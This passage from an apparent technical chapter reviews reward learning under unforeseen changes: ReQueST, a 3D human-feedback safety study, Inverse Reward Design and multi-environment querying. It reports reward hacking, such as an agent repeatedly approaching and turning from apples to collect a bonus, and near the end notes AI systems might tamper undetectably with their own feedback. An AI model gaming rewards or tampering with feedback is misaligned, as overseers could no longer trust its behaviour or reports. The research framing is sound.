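3. A person labels each step of these clips as good, unsafe or neutral, and several networks learn to predict the labels. Each label has a fixed reward, such as 1, −10 and 0. A step that is probably neutral but has a 20% chance of being unsafe therefore gets −2.
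4. The second and third steps repeat until the person is satisfied with the reward model.
5. The agent then plans with the simulator. It tries out sequences of actions, carries out the start of the one with the highest predicted reward, and plans again.

To construct a clip τ, the program solves

$$\tau_{\text{query}}=\arg\max_{\tau}\; J(\tau)+\lambda\log p_\phi(\tau)$$

Here p_φ(τ) is the probability of the clip under the simulator, and J measures how informative the clip is expected to be. The setting λ controls how realistic the clips are. At zero, a clip can contain impossible jumps. Reddy and colleagues used four versions of J to find the clips on which the networks disagree most, those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, and those least like the clips already labelled.

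The clips with the highest predicted reward are included to expose reward hacking. In one task, an agent had to cross a square to a goal region. In the early data, states further up and to the right were better, so the reward model predicted the highest reward in the far corner, well past the goal. The program then constructed clips in that corner, the user labelled them neutral, and these labels corrected the reward model before the agent had acted on the mistake.

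The same task included a transfer test. In training, the agent started in the lower left, near the goal. In the test, it started in the upper right, with a trap in its way. Two comparison methods used labels only for real behaviour from the training environment. They never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The ReQueST agent never entered the trap.

This is a clear success, but the test was narrow. A program played the user, and only the starting position changed. Reddy and colleagues also wrote the simulator for this task by hand and set λ to zero, so a clip could jump from the start to any point in the square, including the trap. The result shows that asking about places the agent would not visit by itself helps, but not that a learned simulator would have produced those places.

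Another of their tests, on recognising handwritten digits, has a similar limitation. The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4, but the network that drew the imagined digits was trained on all ten. A network trained without any 3s might not have drawn one for the user to label. When the researchers tested the reward models for the digits and the square in the training environment instead, ReQueST did about as well as labelling real behaviour, or worse. In a third task, a car-racing game with the same conditions in training and testing, ReQueST beat both comparison methods, mostly because the clips from those methods were less varied and rarely showed the car leaving the road.

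ReQueST's labels can stay correct when the environment changes, unlike the old advantage values that sent a robot to a collapsed bridge, because the user labels where a step led rather than whether it was a good idea. If an imagined clip showed the robot in the river, the label "unsafe" would stay correct after the collapse. The agent would still have to update its simulator, or its plans would include a bridge that no longer exists.

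DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) acknowledged that the method had worked only in simulations with relatively simple dynamics. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues then tried it with feedback from real people in a more complicated environment, in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022). An agent with a first-person view had to collect three apples, one behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version of the arena, the agent could fall off the edge.

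Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arenas to supply data for the simulators. Labelling took only another 10 hours. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at every moment, rather than choosing labels. The trained agent collected two of the three apples on average. An agent trained by ordinary trial and error on the true reward collected all three, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST reduced unsafe events in training by a factor of 3 to 20, and the remaining ones were all contractors' mistakes while exploring.

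Contractors drew the curves higher as the agent approached an apple, so the curves were judgements of progress. An agent trained on them alone would have walked up to an apple and stayed there. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a bonus for making the predicted reward rise and then suddenly drop, as it does when the agent eats an apple and the apple vanishes. The agent sometimes collected the bonus by repeatedly approaching an apple and turning sharply away. Summed advantages can produce similar rewarded loops.

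The simulators also made mistakes. Apples appeared and disappeared, and long predictions sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. Rahtz and colleagues had hoped that designers could check an agent's safety by running it in the simulator before deploying it, but concluded that their simulators were not accurate enough. They trained a separate simulator for each of six arenas and tested each agent in the arena it had trained for, so the study did not test what happens when the arena changes. It is still good evidence that people can teach an agent about dangers without the agent having to experience them.

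A 2026 successor, *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues), replaces the automatic search for clips with a human driver. People drove a car in a learned simulator for a few minutes and deliberately did unsafe things. People then compared clips from these drives and said whether their choice was about safety. With typical settings, a clip preferred because the other one was unsafe gets a label of 1, and a clip preferred for another reason gets 0.75. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 0.75 fits best when the partial returns differ by about 1.1, while a label of 1 always favours a larger difference, so safety has more influence on the learned reward.

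Kazantzidis and colleagues report that this way of producing clips needed much less computing than other strategies, and that the safety reasons could make driving safer, though this sometimes reduced performance. But a driver can only try out dangers they think of, which excludes unforeseen changes. The recorded data must also cover enough for the simulator to show those dangers. The researchers recommend including past failures or controlled accidents in the data, such as a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain ones.

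A judge may make a faulty simulator more harmful. *RENEW* (2026) gives the example of a maze whose simulator lets the agent pass through walls. A person who is asked which clip is better may choose the one where the agent goes through the wall, because it reaches the goal sooner. *RENEW* proposes asking people which clip is physically plausible and using their answers to correct the simulator. This should work well for walls, which even infants expect to stay solid. It may work badly after a real change in the transition dynamics, because people who have not noticed the change may find the correct prediction implausible.

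A simulator trained on the table-clearing robot's data from the family's kitchen could show a dropped glass, because glasses occasionally slip. It would probably show drops as rare, as they were when the gripper's pads were new. It could show a hearing aid only if one had appeared in the data or the designers had started from a model trained on much broader material.

### Treating the stated goal as evidence

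People judge behaviour with a particular environment in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to how a robot interprets its reward function. The robot assumes that its designer chose the function because it led to good behaviour in the training environment. The designer may not have intended what the function rewards in other environments.

Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as how many cells of dirt or grass the robot crosses. Let w be the weights the designer really wants, w̃ the weights the designer wrote down, and M̃ the training environment. If φ̃ stands for the average feature counts when the robot follows w̃ in training, then

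$$P(\tilde w\mid w,\tilde M)\propto \exp(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi)$$

The better the resulting behaviour is by the true weights, the more likely the designer is to have written w̃. The number β measures how good the designer is at this. Bayes' rule turns the formula around:

$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

P(w) is what the robot believed before seeing the reward, and Z̃(w) adds up the exponential term for every reward function the designer might have written. This sum is usually impossible to calculate exactly, because the robot would have to work out its best behaviour under each of those functions. As an approximation, the robot can act as if it had seen β demonstrations of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training, and infer the reward from those.

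Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid called Lavaland. A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map contains only dirt, grass and the target, so the designer doesn't think to include lava in the reward. In the test maps, 5% of the cells are lava. A robot that optimizes the reward as written may drive through them.

Under the formula, by contrast, the designer's reward gives the robot no information about the weight on lava. No reward function could have led the robot onto lava in training, so the lava count is zero in φ̃ and in every term of Z̃, and the weight drops out. A penalty for lava is therefore as likely after training as before, even though the designer wrote none.

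Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. Suppose it can take a straight route that crosses one cell of lava and is worth 8 points before counting the lava, or a detour worth 5. It considers three equally likely values for the lava.

| Value of the lava cell | Straight route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 5 |
| 0 | 8 | 5 |
| −10 | −2 | 5 |
| Average | 8 | 5 |
| Worst case | −2 | 5 |

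A robot that maximises the average drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had it choose the route with the best worst case:

$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\min_{w\in\{w_i\}} w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$$

Here ξ is a route and the wᵢ are samples from the robot's beliefs about the true weights. This robot takes the detour.

In the simple versions of Lavaland, the agent reliably avoided lava. It also did so in a harder version where it had no lava feature, only 50 sensor readings for each cell, and lava produced unfamiliar readings. It did less well when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The designers in these experiments were programs with no goal concerning lava, so the results don't show whether real designers make the kind of mistakes the formula assumes.

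If the unfamiliar cell is a pot of gold worth 10, the same caution still makes the robot take the detour, and it loses 13 points. If unfamiliar ground lies across every route, whether the robot moves at all depends on what the worst case is compared with. If the starting position is fixed at zero, staying put scores 0 under every set of weights, while crossing could score −2, so the robot stays where it is. If the comparison is with typical behaviour in training, the robot tries to behave as it did there. This second comparison worked best in the researchers' preliminary tests, probably because the test maps usually still had a familiar route to the target.

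The robot is therefore likely to do nothing when everything looks new at once. If the kitchen robot's features are the colours its camera registers, every plate is unfamiliar under the new lamp, and the robot may leave the table uncleared for no good reason. Worn pads look the same as new ones, so they would not make it cautious. The method responds to unfamiliar features, whether or not they are dangerous. It also works only if some reward function the robot considers is close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the features in Lavaland were red, green and blue values, probably no reward function under consideration would be close enough.

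A robot trained on comparisons could reason in the same way, with the judges in place of the designer. The fitted reward model may assign a definite reward to a hearing aid being in the sink, but the robot would treat that number as arbitrary because none of the judges' comparisons depended on it. This approach goes further than Marklund and Van Roy's use of bootstrapped return, which separates the judge's goal from the judge's expectations but doesn't specify how the agent should handle things the clips never showed.

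A more recent method, from *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), also plans for the worst case, but considers only reward functions that have a given correlation with the stated one. This rules out absurd possibilities and should reduce paralysis. In experiments, the method improved robustness across a range of correlations. However, designers have to set the correlation and a reference policy in advance, and a correlation that was realistic before an unforeseen change may be far too high afterwards.

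### Collecting judgements in several environments

If training scores the agent in only one environment, another option is to use more than one. The table of grips, in which three different reward functions fitted the same data, shows why this helps. Let L be the reward for lifting a glass and D the reward for dropping one. With new pads, 99 quick grips in 100 succeed, and judges who compare decisions reveal only that the average is 0.9. Suppose they also judge a robot with smooth pads, whose grips succeed 80 times in 100 and are worth −1 on average. There are then two equations:

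$$0.99\,L+0.01\,D=0.9,\qquad 0.80\,L+0.20\,D=-1$$

Only L = 1 and D = −9 satisfy both equations. The reward function that gave 189 for a broken glass fits the first but not the second.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a program learning a reward from an agent's behaviour can recover it as fully as is theoretically possible in a small number of experiments, if the program can choose any transition dynamics. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which observing two experts pursue the same goal in sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. An agent can then learn the best policy for any other environment with the same reward. The environments might differ in friction or in the weight of objects,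 for example.

According to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), most earlier methods were designed to copy good behaviour in the environments they were given, even when there were several, and not to generalise to new tasks.

Judges' time is limited, so it matters which environments they see. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, choose the environments first and the questions second. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features, so each comparison rules out some of the possible weights:

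$$w^{\top}\bigl(\Phi(\xi^+)-\Phi(\xi^-)\bigr)\ge 0$$

Φ counts the features of a clip, ξ⁺ is the preferred clip and ξ⁻ is the other one. The algorithm picks environments whose comparisons should rule out different weights, then looks for questions within them that take little effort. This led to much better behaviour in environments held back from training than spreading the same number of questions evenly.

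Larian and colleagues also compared types of feedback. With only five questions, demonstrations narrowed down the weights most, because one demonstration implies that many alternatives were worse. With unlimited data, comparisons did. But even unlimited feedback from one environment left some ambiguity. This is compatible with the theorem of Skalse and colleagues that an ideal judge's comparisons fix the reward of every possible transition, because the judge in the inequality above never makes a mistake and so reveals less than the judge in the theorem.

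Larian and colleagues describe a teacher who already knows the goal and wants to convey it efficiently. A family still finding out what it wants would find it harder to choose the environments.

Feedback from several environments can cover a change in how often known outcomes occur, but not a new kind of outcome. The two equations determine L and D, so the reward function would also be right for pads that succeed only 50 times in 100, although no judge saw any. But if no hearing aid went down the drain in either environment, the reward for losing one appears in neither equation and could take any value. In the inequality, the feature count for that outcome is zero for both clips, just as the lava count was zero in Lavaland. Adding more environments without hearing aids would not determine that reward either.

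These methods also assume that people want the same thing in every situation. Once the family starts saving leftovers, no single reward function fits the comparisons made both before and after the change unless it takes the hens into account.

Designers have to think of what to vary, so variety helps with unforeseen changes mainly when those changes are new combinations of things the designers varied. Even then, variety may correct only the reward, and a policy that was never trained in the new conditions may still fail.

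### Noticing novelty and asking

The 2017 algorithm used disagreement between its reward models to choose clips, and the same disagreement could serve as a warning that a situation is new. ReQueST measures it at each step as

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}D_{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p)$$

where pᵢ is the prediction of network i, p̄ is the average prediction of all m networks, and D_KL measures how far apart the two are. Suppose four networks estimate the probability that putting a hearing aid in the sink is unsafe. If two say 0.9 and two say 0.1, the disagreement is 0.37. If all four say 0.1, it is zero, although all four are wrong.

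This blind spot is one reason why ReQueST also looks for clips unlike any the user has labelled. Reddy and colleagues found these clips helpful early on, when the networks' disagreement was not yet a good guide. But novelty is hard to measure too. In the digit test, the clips that scored as most novel often looked like digits the user had already labelled, and once the user had labelled enough clips, leaving these out improved the results. Leaving out the clips on which the networks disagreed most made results worse on digits and in the square with the trap.

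In these experiments, disagreement helped to choose questions before the agent started work. Using it as an alarm afterwards would be harder, because a missed warning in the kitchen could mean a lost hearing aid rather than a wasted question. Too many false alarms would probably lead the family to ignore them.

One advantage of asking after deployment is that the agent knows more about its environment, so it can better judge which answer would most improve its behaviour there. Reddy and colleagues could not calculate this before deployment, partly because they assumed no knowledge of that environment. Suppose a robot is already standing in front of the lava. If it learns the value of the cell before it chooses a route, it gets 18, 8 or 5 points in the three cases, an average of 10.3. Without asking, the best average is 8. The answer is therefore worth 2.3 points, and the robot should ask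 if the penalty for a question is smaller than that. If the lava is nowhere near its route, the answer is worth nothing and the robot need not ask.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such follow-up questions to be the key to dealing with misspecified rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explored learning actively from the designer. Asking questions would also help a robot that has stopped acting, because it can go back to clearing the table once it is told that the lamp is harmless.

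A robot can also choose the form of its question. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) consider robots that can do their main task but don't know which side effects people mind. In one example, a robot crossing a room might knock over a vase, which is a mild problem on carpet and a severe one on a hard floor.

The robot begins by assuming that nothing it does is harmful. It groups similar states together and asks about at least one state in each group. It can ask a person to approve an action, correct it, choose the safer of two actions or demonstrate a safe one. Some forms also ask how severe the problem is, and another uses the direction of the person's gaze. The robot chooses a form by weighing how much it has learned from that form so far against the effort it requires and the chance that the person will respond. It then asks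 more questions in the groups where its predictions were furthest from the answers:

$$D_{KL}(p^{t}\,\|\,q^{t-1})$$

Here pᵗ is what people have said up to round t, and qᵗ⁻¹ is what the robot predicted in the previous round. Unlike disagreement between networks, this measure can reveal a confident mistake, because it compares the robot's predictions with people's answers. It can do so only in states that somebody has been asked about. If the robot's features don't distinguish a hearing aid from a crumb, both end up in the same group, and an answer about the crumb will seem to apply to both.

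Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method on four simulated tasks and report that it learned efficiently from few answers. All the questions came during a learning phase, so the tests show how to use a limited number of questions, but not how to recognise that the environment has changed since the last question.

### Changes too fast or too subtle to judge

Anand and Saisubramanian assume that human feedback is immediate and accurate. But the contractors in the 2017 experiments took 3 to 5 seconds to compare two clips, and a glass that slips from a table 75 centimetres high hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so it would break before anyone answered. For fast events, the robot has to ask before it acts, or stop in a safe position and wait, though a car on a motorway may have no such position.

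Imagined clips largely remove the time pressure. In the 3D study, contractors took about 90 seconds to judge a clip that lasted less than a second. This is one of the strongest reasons to collect feedback in a simulator, but it only helps if the simulator includes the fast event.

Some dangers also arise without warning. Rahtz and colleagues point out that their method relies partly on nearly unsafe states, such as standing close to an edge. When they removed every fall from the simulator's training data, the agent was about as safe as before, presumably because contractors still marked it down for going near the edge. A robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly, so contractors would have no nearly unsafe state to mark down. Designers could train the simulator on plastic cups and hope that it generalises. The robot might also stay safe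 by keeping to behaviour that people liked, unless the danger lies on the way to the goal.

Extra time may not help a judge notice subtle changes. Suppose the pads wear slightly and the failure rate of a quick grip rises from 1% to 2%. Someone who watches 100 quick grips would then see two dropped glasses on average instead of one. But a robot with unworn pads also drops two or more in about 26% of such series, so two dropped glasses would be poor evidence of wear. The robot's own records over thousands of grips would show the difference more reliably than any judge.

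Records are less useful when the harm is hard to recognise. Reddy and colleagues say a person may be unable to tell whether an agent is doing well at tasks such as running a public transport system or choosing a sequence of drug treatments. Rahtz and colleagues add that future AI systems may find ways to tamper with their own feedback that people cannot detect. A clip of such tampering would look fine to the judge whether it was imagined or real. Both groups point to research on helping people evaluate work they could not judge alone, for example with assistance from other AI systems. Those assistants would also need training, which would raise the same questions about unforeseen changes.
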